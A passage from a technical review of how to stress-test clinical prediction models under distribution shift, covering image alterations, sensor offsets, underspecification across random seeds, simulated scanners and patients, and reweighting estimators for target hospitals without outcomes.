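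Differences between real photographs affected the model's decisions even more than simple edits did. Clinics often photograph a lesion several times, from different angles and at different magnifications. For 24 of the 79 lesions the hospital had photographed repeatedly (30%), the model's decision depended on which photograph it received. This is the most convincing result in the study, because the photographs were real and showed the same lesion on the same day. It also suggests that simple edits understate the variation within a single clinic, just as they can understate the effect of a new scanner.

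The model's training data included rotated, brightened and darkened images, a common way to make a network less sensitive to such changes, but this wasn't enough here. Averaging the model's predictions over several altered copies of each photograph did not improve the AUROC either. A similar approach worked better in *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, where adding even a few altered images to the training data noticeably reduced errors on tilted, blurred and rotated images. Altered training images can help, but a developer who has used them still needs to run the test.

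Young and colleagues also found a calibration problem unrelated to altered images. Based on the data used to calibrate the model, its accuracy on the veterans' hospital photographs should have been 90.7%, but it was 77.2%. They also tested the model on two skin conditions missing from its training data, actinic keratosis and seborrheic keratosis. It was about as confident in its predictions for these as for melanomas, a problem that rotating images of melanomas and moles would not have revealed.

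### Raising the severity step by step

In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) altered chest X-rays and skin photographs at six levels of severity. They blurred the images and changed their contrast, brightness, sharpness and gamma (which mainly affects the mid-tones), one type of change at a time. Performance changed steadily with severity. A tester could therefore look for the mildest alteration that pushes performance past a stated limit, much as stability measures the smallest damaging shift in the patient mix.

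In most of their tests, the AUROC hardly changed, but the sensitivity and false alarm rate at a fixed threshold did. This can happen when an alteration raises or lowers everyone's score together. For example, dividing every risk from the ovarian tumour model ADNEX by 100 would keep the AUROC the same but put every woman below the threshold.

Two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had more stable sensitivity and false alarm rates than two networks of an older type. But one transformer lost much of this advantage when the researchers trained it without first using ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. A network's design may therefore matter less than its earlier training. Results also differed between patient groups, including Black patients, who made up only 7% of the development data for the chest X-ray models. Adding more kinds of altered images to the training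 data generally made the models more stable, but for some designs it made results worse for women.

Later studies give a mixed picture of which alterations do the most harm. *MultiDentNet* tested a classifier of lesions in the mouth:

| Alteration | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 0.995 |
| Lower resolution | 93.5% | 0.991 |
| Brightness raised by 20% | 87.9% | 0.947 |
| Contrast raised by 20% | 83.6% | 0.957 |
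| Random noise | 60.8% | 0.649 |

Extra contrast reduced the AUROC by only 0.04 but made the model wrong almost four times as often. Noise increased errors too, but it also ruined the model's ranking of patients, which a new threshold can't fix.

Noise was also the most harmful alteration for the skin lesion model in *DVM-SLC*; changes in brightness, contrast or colour harmed it less. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Robust XAI*, hue and brightness caused most of the variation in a melanoma model's predictions, but that study varied only five optical properties, which did not include noise. None of these results is a safe basis for assuming that a new model will tolerate a change in colour.

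Such rankings also depend on how strong each alteration is, and there is no obvious amount of blur that equals a 20% rise in contrast. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) sets five levels of severity using a standard measure of image similarity, which makes the levels easier to compare. It also adds faults specific to each kind of scan, such as scattered radiation and wrong exposure in X-rays. But these tests don't establish how often a hospital's machines produce such images, which requires measurements from real equipment.

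Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that performance on simply altered inputs can predict performance in real conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compared models that label the parts of an image. The models' average performance over many artificial alterations correlated very strongly with their performance on real images taken in conditions such as fog, snow and darkness. But performance with artificial fog alone, or altered brightness alone, correlated only weakly with performance on those real images. A tester should therefore use a range of alterations, even when one of them seems to match the expected change. Such a correlation is also more useful for choosing between models than for predicting how much accuracy a hospital would lose.

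### A glucose sensor that reads too high

Numeric inputs can be altered in the same way. In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) studied a model for people with type 1 diabetes who wear a sensor that measures glucose every five minutes. The model predicts whether glucose will fall below 70 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) within the next hour. The data came from a trial of 225 adults, each with about six months of readings, and the researchers held out a quarter of the patients for testing.

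With unaltered readings, the model had an AUROC of 0.946, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. Low glucose followed only 4.7% of the readings, so these figures imply that about 22% of alerts were correct.

The researchers then took 100,000 readings from the test data, raised or lowered them by 5 or 20 mg/dL, and recalculated the model's 29 inputs. They kept the original outcomes because sensor error doesn't affect when a person's glucose actually falls. The offsets are within the range of differences between sensors and devices, which have historically reached 50 mg/dL.

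An offset of 5 mg/dL in either direction changed sensitivity and specificity by up to about 0.1. Leung and colleagues call this mild, but a fall of 0.1 in sensitivity would raise the share of missed lows from 10% to 20%. An offset of +20 mg/dL lowered sensitivity significantly but did not noticeably lower the AUROC. The offset probably lowers everyone's predicted risk together, since a person at 75 mg/dL appears to be at 95 and everyone else's reading rises too. The order of patients by risk, which determines the AUROC, would then hardly change, but fewer patients would reach the alert threshold. Someone who monitored only the AUROC would miss these lost warnings.

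The offset also changes who gets a prediction, because the model makes none for people whose reading is already below 70. Someone with a true glucose of 60 has a reading of 80 and is now included in the test. The AUROCs with and without the offset are therefore calculated on slightly different sets of readings, which could hide some of the damage.

Random errors had the opposite effect from a high offset. When the researchers added noise of 5% to 20% to each reading, specificity fell sharply because the model predicted too many lows. The model relies heavily on how fast glucose is changing, and noise makes steady glucose look unsteady. At 100 mg/dL, 5% noise makes the difference between consecutive readings vary by about 7 mg/dL, or 1.4 mg/dL per minute, which is above the 1.2 that the study uses as one of its criteria for highly variable glucose.

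The noise in this test was independent between readings. Errors in a real sensor probably persist across readings, which would disturb the rate of change less, so the test may be too harsh. Leung and colleagues describe their scenarios as idealised, and the data came from an older generation of sensor. A hospital could still use the results to decide what to ask a manufacturer about a new device, starting with whether it reads systematically higher than the old one.

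### Patients who should look worse

A tester also has to check that predictions change when they should, because a model that gives everyone the same predicted risk would pass every test described so far. No alteration could change its decisions. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) ran this check on models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care.

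The researchers started with records of real patients who had survived and had healthy vital signs. They then replaced one or more vital signs, such as temperature or breathing rate, with values from the range seen in the data, including dangerously high and low ones. This produced 177,507 constructed cases. Since the alterations represented sicker patients, the researchers relabeled each critical case as a death and counted how often a model's predicted risk was high enough to match that label.

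The models compared were a logistic regression and two neural networks. One network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads measurements in time order. The other was a channel-wise LSTM, which processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

| Model | Cases recognised, one critical vital sign | Cases recognised, several critical vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
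| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

The channel-wise network performed worst of the three models when one vital sign was critical and best when several were. When a patient's temperature stayed below 34 °C, the network predicted a risk of 1% to 8%, far below its threshold of 22%. Logistic regression could respond to very high values of a vital sign or to very low ones, but not to both. When six vital signs were critically high at once, it gave every test case a lower risk than the healthy patient on whom the researchers had based it.

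The percentages should be read with some caution, partly because they depend on the new labels. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases, and the researchers labelled the rest using published ranges for vital signs. Many real patients with one dangerous vital sign survive, so "death" is a rough label for high risk. Nearly all the cases also came from five real patients, so 177,507 greatly overstates the amount of independent evidence. There may also be no real patient whose temperature stays below 34 °C for two days while everything else remains healthy.

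A doctor can recognize some of the failures without knowing a patient's true risk. The Glasgow Coma Scale scores how well a patient's eyes, speech and movement respond, and lower scores are worse. The channel-wise network predicted a 1% risk for a patient with normal eye and speech scores but no movement. When the movement score improved from 1 to 3, the predicted risk rose to 58%, when it should have fallen. Patients who are awake and speaking normally but can't move at all must be rare, so the network had probably seen few of them.

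Testing whether a prediction moves in the expected direction when an input changes is easier to defend than assigning a new outcome to the altered input. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) applies this kind of test to prostate cancer, comparing changes in predicted risk with the direction clinicians expect for each input. It links violations to underspecification, in which ordinary test scores can't distinguish a model that behaves sensibly from one that doesn't.

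### Equal test scores, different models

Suppose that at one hospital, patients with failing kidneys have abnormal blood results and also get their blood tested at unusual hours. A model could predict kidney injury from the results, the hours, or both. If the two signs nearly always occur together, all these models have about the same average loss on held-out patients from that hospital. Training therefore doesn't favor any one of them, and an arbitrary detail such as the random seed can determine which one it produces. But if another hospital tests everybody at unusual hours, a model that relies on the hours will predict poorly there.

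D'Amour and colleagues look for this problem in three steps:

1. Train the same model several times, changing only the random seed or another detail that should not matter.
2. Confirm that the resulting models have nearly equal scores on the ordinary test set.
3. Run the same stress test on each model and compare the results.

If all the models get worse by the same amount, the cause is probably something they share, such as the training data. If some get much worse than others, the training procedure does not determine the relevant behaviour, which varies by chance from model to model. The tester also has to rule out sampling error, because scores vary more on a small stress test set even when the models are equally good.

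The clearest numbers come from tests on everyday photographs, for which D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network. Average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test images and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, while the standard deviation between copies rose from 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was at best a weak predictor of its accuracy on altered ones, and copies that did well on one alteration did not reliably do well on another.

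Researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The stress test used 287 images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The AUROC varied more between copies on these images than on the 3,712 images of the ordinary test set. A statistical test that allowed for the smaller sample gave a p-value of 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Two of the copies had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital with that camera would get different predicted risks depending on which copy the developer released. The test covered only one unfamiliar camera, and another might have caused less disagreement.

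### Kidney injury and the hospital's timetable

The same thing happened with health records. D'Amour and colleagues used data on 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to train a model that predicts, every six hours, whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. They trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. On the ordinary test, the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for how common kidney injury was, ranged only from 34.59 to 36.61.

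Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For most patients, the hospitals measured it in the morning as part of a large routine set of tests. Patients who needed closer watching often had extra measurements at other times, with fewer other tests. The time of a measurement and the tests done with it can therefore show that staff were worried, just as the lactate orders can in the sepsis models.

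The researchers altered these signals in two ways. They moved each patient's whole record to a different time of day, and they deleted the blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, leaving a basic set of seven. The models did worse on the altered records, and their scores were more spread out, especially after both changes.

A model that didn't rely on the timetable could also have lost some accuracy, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests carried real information about patients' health. That doesn't explain why the versions differed from each other. The strongest evidence comes from two versions with the same design but different seeds. The changes affected one version's predicted risks far more than the other's, and most of the decisions that flipped were for different patients or at different times in the two versions. The 15 versions as a group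 are weaker evidence about seeds because they also include three designs.

In a preliminary experiment, a version of the model trained without the time of day scored the same on the ordinary test as the original. The developers could therefore have removed that input without any apparent loss of accuracy at the original hospitals.

### Testing the model that hospitals will use

Predictions for individual patients can be unstable even without a distribution shift. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) retrained models on simulated data and found nearly equal overall scores each time, but for flexible neural networks, changing only the random seed altered individual predictions about as much as drawing a new training sample. Differences between seeds can also make a comparison between two products misleading. *Accounting for Underspecification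 in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that researchers in medical imaging need stronger evidence to call one model better than another once they allow for these differences.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result describes one trained model, while claims about a design or training method require testing models trained with several random seeds. Both kinds of test are useful to a developer, but retraining only shows which behaviours vary by chance between training runs. It can't establish how the released model behaves. If nine of ten retinal models handle a new camera well, a hospital still needs to know whether it has the one that doesn't.

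A model that averages several copies still needs testing. The melanoma model averaged five networks, and its decisions still changed when the photographs were altered. A developer could instead train many copies and release the one that performs best under stress. This is sensible, but that copy's score will be partly luck, so the developer should test it again on patients whose data weren't used to choose it. The result also applies only to the alterations tested, because a copy that performs well on blurred photographs may not perform well when the contrast changes.

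Any later retraining produces a different model, even if the code and the ordinary test score stay the same. For example, each hospital can tune Epic's second sepsis model on its own patients. A stress test of one hospital's version is useful background for other hospitals, but each still has to test its own version.

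## Can simulated images and patients stand in for missing data?

A hospital about to buy a new scanner may have no images from it with a confirmed diagnosis. Reweighting the source data can't supply the missing images, and raising the contrast of old X-rays only crudely imitates different equipment. A tester can instead simulate the missing images or patients with a computer model. This helps only if the clinical model makes similar errors on simulated and real data.

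### The same chest on another scanner

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, by Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, uses a generator trained on medical images and a record of which scanner took each one. For chest X-rays, the generator also uses the patient's recorded sex. It produces a new image in three steps:

1. Infer the latent variables of a real image, which are numbers describing whatever the scanner and recorded sex don't account for, such as the patient's anatomy.
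2. Replace the scanner, the recorded sex or both with a different value.
3. Build a new image from the same latent variables and the new value.

The result is a counterfactual image, an estimate of how the same patient's scan would have looked on the other scanner. The tester runs the unchanged classifier on it and keeps the original diagnosis as the label, since a different scanner doesn't change whether someone has pneumonia.

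To check the method, the researchers used PadChest, a public collection of over 160,000 X-rays. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one manufacturer, Philips or IDC, and tested them on the other's. They also trained on one recorded sex and tested on the other, then changed both manufacturer and sex at once. For mammography, they trained classifiers to sort breast density into four categories using images from one scanner in another collection, EMBED, and tested them on images from three other scanners. Each experiment used three network designs with three random seeds.

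The real test images had the same mix of diagnoses as the original ones, and for X-rays also the same mix of ages, so these couldn't explain a change in performance. The researchers then compared the change on simulated images with the change on real ones:

| Change | Correlation, simulated images | Correlation, best simple alteration | Direction of change correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
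| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Both, chest X-ray | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammography | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

The simple alterations were changes in gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur, each at one fixed strength. Classifiers trained on Philips X-rays surprisingly did better on IDC ones, a result that the simulated images reproduced but the simple alterations did not.

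### Choosing a classifier and predicting its loss

A simulation can correctly rank classifiers by how much performance they will lose on a new scanner but get the size of the losses wrong. Suppose it predicts that two classifiers will lose 0.01 and 0.02 of AUROC, and they actually lose 0.05 and 0.10. The ranking is right, but a hospital that relied on the simulation and would tolerate a loss of up to 0.03 would wrongly accept both.

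In mammography, the simulated images underestimated the loss in performance. On one scanner, the Senograph 2000D, they mispredicted AUROC by 0.031 on average. The simple alterations predicted almost no loss and were off by 0.033 to 0.040, so the simulation probably captured only a small part of the real loss. Simulation did better for classifiers that moved to Philips X-rays, where its average error was 0.017 in average precision (which measures the area under the precision-recall curve), compared with 0.041 for the best simple alteration.

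The correlation of 0.93 is also weaker evidence on ranking than it appears. It pools nine classifiers tested on Philips images, where performance fell on average, with nine tested on IDC images, where it rose. A simulation that reproduces this difference will have a high correlation even if it can't rank the classifiers within each group.

Kendall's τ, another of the study's measures, depends on how many pairs of results the simulation puts in the right order. For scanner changes, τ was 0.49, which means the simulation ordered about 114 of the 153 pairs correctly. But 81 of the 153 pairs compare a move to Philips with a move to IDC. If every classifier changed in the same direction as its group's average, the simulation got all 81 right. That leaves about 33 correct out of the 72 pairs in which both classifiers moved to the same scanner, which is no better than chance. For recorded sex, the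 same arithmetic gives at least 49 out of 72. The scanner experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can tell a harmful move from a harmless one, but not that it can pick the best classifier for a given scanner.

The real changes are uncertain too, because the real Philips test set included only 121 images with pneumonia and the smallest set in the combined experiment had 54. The 18 results are not independent, since the classifiers shared test images and training procedures. The researchers report no p-values for the correlations.

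### What the generator has to see first

The generator's training data included images from the target scanners, but not the diagnoses for those images or any images of the test patients. The method therefore suits a hospital that has many images from a new scanner but few diagnoses for them. This is a common problem. If 2% of patients have pneumonia, for example, doctors have to review about 5,000 X-rays to find 100 cases. The method can't predict the effect of a scanner that hasn't produced any images yet.

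It also relies on a simple causal graph, a diagram of what affects what. In the graph, scanner and recorded sex both affect the image but aren't linked to each other or to disease. Yet in the X-ray test data, pneumonia was three times as common with one manufacturer's scanners as with the other's (6.1% and 2.0%). A generator trained without diagnoses could learn signs of pneumonia as part of a scanner's style, and so add or remove them slightly when it changes the scanner. The effect is probably small when so few patients have pneumonia, but it could be large for a portable machine that staff use only for the sickest patients.

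Changing the recorded sex is harder to interpret because the generator changes whatever differs between men's and women's images in its training data, which may include both anatomy and how staff took the X-ray.

### Editing a disease out of an X-ray

In an earlier approach, the tester describes the change in words. For *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on 487,680 chest X-rays paired with text from radiology reports or lists of abnormalities. The tester enters a phrase such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", which radiologists use for a normal chest X-ray, and marks one area to change and another to preserve.

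The preserved area is necessary because generators learn the same misleading associations as classifiers. Doctors treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) by inserting a chest drain, so the two usually appear together. When the researchers used an older method to remove a pneumothorax from an image, the drain disappeared too.

Only 16 images in a real test set showed a chest drain without a pneumothorax, so researchers created 628 more by editing images to remove the pneumothorax and keep the drain. A classifier with 93.3% accuracy on the ordinary test set classified only 17.9% of the edited images correctly, which suggests that it relied on drains to recognise pneumothorax.

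Poor editing could also have caused the failure, so the researchers ran the same test on a second classifier, which had been trained to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%. A similar comparison for COVID-19 showed an even clearer difference. When the researchers removed the signs of disease, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 5.5% for a classifier whose positive and negative training images came from different sources, but went from 74.4% to 76.0% for one trained on images from a single source.

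The fall in accuracy from 93.3% to 17.9% is larger than any hospital should expect, because every edited image showed a drain without a pneumothorax, the one combination the classifier usually misclassifies. To estimate a hospital's loss, the tester also needs to know how common such images are there. If they rose from 1% of images to 10%, accuracy would fall to about 86%.

Another experiment shows how much editing quality matters. The researchers added fluid to images of healthy lungs and had a model trace the outline of the lungs. The model's overlap score fell from 95.5 to 93.9 with RadEdit, but to 78.9 with the older method. The larger drop probably occurred because the older method moved the edges of the lungs, which made the recorded outline wrong. A tester who used only that method would have blamed the model for a loss of nearly 17 points. Pérez-García and colleagues warn that a drop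 on edited images may not reflect real-world performance.

### A crowded emergency department

Some shifts affect a whole hospital. In *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models*, Delos Reyes, Capurro and Geard (2026) simulated an emergency department during a mass-casualty incident such as an earthquake. In an agent-based model, each simulated person follows a set of rules, and effects such as queues emerge from their combined behaviour. Their model is based on the Boston hospital that supplied the data for the MIMIC-IV database. They used the simulation to test models that predict on arrival whether a patient will stay longer than four hours.

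Each simulated patient is a copy of a real one from the test data, with the same age, vital signs, medical history and steps of care, including how long each step took. The researchers shortened unusually long gaps between steps because they assumed these were partly waiting, which the simulator adds itself. Patients arrive at random, the most urgent get the first free beds, and everyone waits when the staff or equipment they need are busy.

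To impose an incident, the researchers changed one condition for four simulated days. They raised arrivals by 5% to 20%, removed 5% to 20% of clinicians, or delayed laboratory tests by 5 to 20 minutes. They ran each version 1,000 times and tested a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network. These are the results for gradient boosting under the most severe conditions:

| | Median stay | Stays over 4 hours | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Long stays missed per 100 patients |
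|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 5.8 hours | 75% | 95% | 79% | 4.1 |
| 20% more arrivals | 9.1 hours | 87% | 91% | 88% | 8.0 |
| 20% fewer clinicians | 8.7 hours | 88% | 92% | 89% | 7.2 |
| Tests delayed by 20 minutes | 8.4 hours | 89% | 92% | 91% | 7.2 |

Across all the models and conditions, sensitivity fell by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the models missed 1 to 5 more long stays per 100 patients.

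The rise in positive predictive value comes from the longer queues, not from better predictions. In every row, the model predicts a long stay for about 90% of patients, because its inputs don't include how busy the department is. With 20% more arrivals, 88% of those patients do stay longer than four hours, but so do 87% of all patients. The prediction has become almost useless, although sensitivity falls by only 4 points. Delos Reyes and colleagues suggest adding measures of the department's workload to the inputs.

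Under normal conditions, the simulator matched the real department well. The median simulated stay was 5.81 hours, compared with 5.85 in the records, and 79% of patients' real stays fell within the range of their simulated ones. The three models also had nearly the same sensitivity and positive predictive value on simulated patients as on real ones. But the researchers had calibrated the simulator to this hospital, and they had no records from a real incident. Their simulated incident mainly tests crowding, because it brings in only the usual mix of patients, whereas an earthquake would bring many people with crush injuries.

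### Groups too small to test

Sometimes the source data include relevant patients, but too few of them. If a test set has 20 patients from a small ethnic group and the model is right for 16, its accuracy in that group could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose a method called 3S (synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing). The tester trains a generator on the whole test set, uses it to create many more patients like those in the small group, and measures the model's performance on them. This adds no new patients, but it uses information from the others. If risk rises with age in the same way in every group, for example, the generator can learn that pattern from everyone. The estimate then varies less by chance, but it will be wrong if the small group follows a different pattern, which may be exactly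 what the tester wanted to find out.

On five medical and financial datasets, 3S generally estimated accuracy better than the ordinary test set did, judged against a much larger real sample. For groups defined by two characteristics, its average error was about 12 percentage points, compared with 20 for the ordinary test set. The error depends heavily on the generator. In an income dataset, the error for the largest racial group was 0.3 points with the chosen generator but 16 and 26 points with two others. When a group had fewer than ten real patients, the method's uncertainty intervals became too wide to be useful.

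The researchers also used 3S to predict how seven models built on US prostate cancer data would perform on UK patients. They took the distribution of a few characteristics from the UK data and generated the rest from patterns in the US data. The models ranked in the same order on the simulated patients as on the real UK patients, and the performance estimates were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 for the unadjusted US test set. However, the researchers had selected the data so that half the patients in each country had died, whereas 94% survived in the full US dataset. In a similar test between regions of Brazil, the average error was 4.5 points, but the estimate for a neural network was off by 18. Van Breugel and colleagues say that simulated shifts can still reveal trends when the absolute estimates are inaccurate.

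Later studies extended the idea to other kinds of data. In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) generated intensive care records for 32 groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. In 72% to 84% of the groups, the synthetic patients gave a better estimate of AUROC than a small real sample did. However, the generator had trained on all the real patients in the comparison, while the small sample contained only a fifth of them. A tester with only that fifth to train on would have a worse generator.

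The same problem affects *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers generated chest CT images to test a COVID-19 classifier. Ranking age and sex groups by the classifier's performance gave the same order on the synthetic images as on a large real sample. But the researchers had trained the generator on 72% of the images from which they drew that sample. Another classifier identified the intended age group in only about a third of the synthetic images, compared with a fifth expected by chance. The researchers recommend using such images to rank groups, not to estimate performance in each one.

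Generators also tend to be least accurate for small groups. In *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data* (2024), the best method's records resembled real ones less closely in most subgroups than in the whole population. A large synthetic sample can make estimates look far more precise than they are. For example, a tester could generate 100,000 patients from the original 20 and calculate an interval less than one percentage point wide. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes research that found severely miscalibrated intervals when analysts treated synthetic data as real, and later corrections that largely fixed the problem.

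### Checking a simulator without the real event

A simulator should at least match ordinary data, but that doesn't establish what would happen in a disaster. Two simulators could give the same results for every normal day and different results for an earthquake, much as two trained models can have equal test scores and behave differently under shift. In the emergency department simulator, for instance, each step of a patient's care takes as long during the incident as on a normal day, apart from laboratory delays that the researchers imposed in some runs. Real staff might work faster, skip tests or send people home early. A tester can change such rules and report the range of results. If the model's loss varies widely across reasonable rules, its size in a real incident remains uncertain.

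A stronger check is to test the simulator against a milder event that did happen. A hospital could calibrate it on quiet weeks, then see whether it predicts the lengths of stay and the model's errors in the hospital's busiest week. This requires the hospital's own records, because public databases such as MIMIC omit much of the information on how busy a department was. Poor predictions would be a good reason to distrust the simulator, though accurate ones would not prove that it works for a disaster.

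For scanners, the tester can compare simulated and real losses on equipment the hospital already has. In the mammography experiment, the average errors in AUROC on the three scanners were 0.003, 0.007 and 0.031. If a fourth scanner were drawn at random from the same group, its error would have a 25% chance of being larger than all three, so 0.031 isn't a reliable upper limit.

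## What can be learned from the target hospital before use?

A hospital considering a model usually has records of its own patients, but it may have few outcomes to compare with the predictions, for example because the outcome is death within ten years or a diagnosis that nobody has looked for. The records still show what kinds of patients the hospital treats. A tester can combine them with outcomes from the source hospital to estimate the model's loss at the target hospital.

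### Weights from patients without outcomes

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) sets out the method for covariate shift. The tester pools the patients of both hospitals and fits a second model to predict which hospital each patient came from. Each source patient is then weighted by the predicted odds of having come from the target hospital.

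In the earlier example, 20% of the source patients and 40% of the target patients are over 75. With 1,000 records from each hospital, the odds that a record comes from the target hospital are 400 to 200 for a patient over 75 and 600 to 800 for a younger one, which gives the same weights of 2 and 0.75. A logistic regression can produce such weights based on dozens of characteristics at once.

Like any reweighting for covariate shift, the method assumes that every kind of patient at the target hospital also occurs in the source data, and that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both places. The tester can at least partly check the first assumption, but checking the second requires outcomes from the target hospital. The second assumption is more plausible when the weights use many characteristics, including ones that the clinical model ignores.

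Weighting can accurately estimate a clinical model's error in the target population even if the model is misspecified. In a simulation, Steingrimsson and colleagues tested a deliberately oversimplified model whose mean squared error in the target population was 66.3. The weighted estimate was also 66.3, while the unweighted estimate from the source data was 34.5. For a correctly specified model, the true error in the target population was 45.8 and the unweighted estimate was 22.5. Even a correctly specified model can therefore have twice the error in a new population if that population has more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict.

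### From a lung screening trial to the public

A tester can also use the source data to predict the loss for each kind of patient and average those predictions over the target patients. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) combines this with weighting. The combined estimator is doubly robust, which means that with enough data it gives the right answer if either the weights or the predicted losses are right.

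They applied it to a model that predicts whether a person will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. The source data came from 25,825 people in a large US trial of CT screening. The target population was all US adults who met the trial's entry criteria, represented by 189 participants in a national health survey. The survey didn't follow people over time, so it had no outcomes. Its participants were less educated and more racially diverse than those in the trial.

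| Method | Estimated Brier score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Predicted losses | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Both combined | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three estimates were substantially higher than the unadjusted one. Their agreement is reassuring about the weights and the predicted losses, but they all depend on the same assumption about outcomes. That assumption is doubtful here because everyone in the source data was offered CT scans, which can detect cancers years before symptoms appear. People in the survey with the same characteristics would probably get fewer diagnoses within six years unless they had scans too.

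If about 5% of people developed cancer, a model that gave everybody the average risk would also score 0.049, so a hospital needs other measures as well. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives estimators of sensitivity, specificity and AUROC for a target population without outcomes. One starts by estimating each target patient's risk from the source data. If those risks add up to 60 expected cases, and patients above the alert threshold account for 45 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 75%. The tester shouldn't simply take these risks from the model under test, since that would assume its predictions are correct.

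### Outcomes that depend on a doctor's order

The source hospital's outcomes may be incomplete too. A troponin result exists only if a doctor ordered the test, and doctors don't order it at random. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The patients with known outcomes may differ from the hospital's other patients, who may in turn differ from the target hospital's patients.

Take the two hospitals with 20% and 40% of patients over 75. Suppose the model's average loss is 0.30 for patients over 75 and 0.10 for younger ones, and that the source hospital tests 20% of the older patients and 50% of the younger. The true loss at the target hospital is 0.18, but most ways of using the tested patients give a lower figure:

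| Correction | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.118 |
| Only for who got the test | 0.140 |
| Only for the difference between hospitals | 0.142 |
| Both | 0.180 |

To make both corrections, the tester divides each tested patient's weight by the patient's probability of getting the test. A patient over 75 then has a weight of 2 / 0.2 = 10, and a younger patient has a weight of 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5.

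Ulichney and Coston developed their estimator for this double problem. The tester needs the characteristics of patients at both hospitals, a record of which source patients had the test, and the results for those who did. The target hospital doesn't have to supply any outcomes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pool the patients and estimate g(x), the probability that a patient with characteristics x comes from the target hospital.
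2. Among source patients, estimate t(x), the probability of getting the test.
3. Among tested source patients, estimate μ(x), the model's expected loss.
4. Average μ(x) over the target patients.
5. For each tested source patient, subtract μ(x) from the actual loss and multiply the difference by the patient's weight. Add up these corrections, divide by the number of target patients, and add the result to the average from step 4.

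With n target patients, the estimate is

(1/n) × [ Σ_target μ(x) + Σ_tested w(x) × (ℓ − μ(x)) ], where w(x) = g(x) / [(1 − g(x)) × t(x)].

As in the worst-case method, the tester estimates these functions from one set of patients and applies them to another. The correction makes the result less sensitive to errors in the functions, so if the weights and the expected losses are each wrong by 10%, the estimate is wrong by only about 1%.

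The estimator keeps the two assumptions about the hospitals and adds two about testing. Every kind of source patient must have some chance of getting the test. Tested and untested patients with the same recorded characteristics must also have the same distribution of outcomes.

### Four hospitals in the eICU database

Ulichney and Coston tried the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. The source was hospital 208, whose patients were close to the database's average in age and ethnicity. Compared with them, patients at the three target hospitals were younger and more often African American (hospital 443), more often white (hospital 199), or older (hospital 283).

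In the first experiment, the researchers kept the patients' real characteristics but simulated their outcomes, so they could calculate the true loss. Older patients had a higher risk of the outcome. The researchers kept the share of source patients with a known outcome at about 30%, but made older patients progressively less likely to be tested.

The new estimator had the least bias at all three target hospitals. The method that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the loss, and the error grew as testing became more selective. The method that corrected only for selective labels was about right when hospital 208 was also the target, but was biased elsewhere.

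The comparison was less clear for total error, which includes chance variation as well as bias. The covariate shift method did about as well as the new one at hospital 443, and the selective labels method did about as well at hospital 199. At hospital 283, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method did best.

The covariate shift method was also at an avoidable disadvantage because it calculated its weights from all source patients, including those who weren't tested. Comparing the target patients with only the tested source patients would correct for both problems. In the example with patients over 75, there are 400 target patients for every 40 tested source patients, which again gives a weight of 10. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a tester must account for selective testing, but weaker evidence that this requires a new kind of estimator.

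The simulated outcomes also satisfied the assumptions by design. In other simulations that violated them, every method became more biased as an unrecorded factor more strongly influenced both testing and outcomes, or as outcomes for similar patients differed more between the two places.

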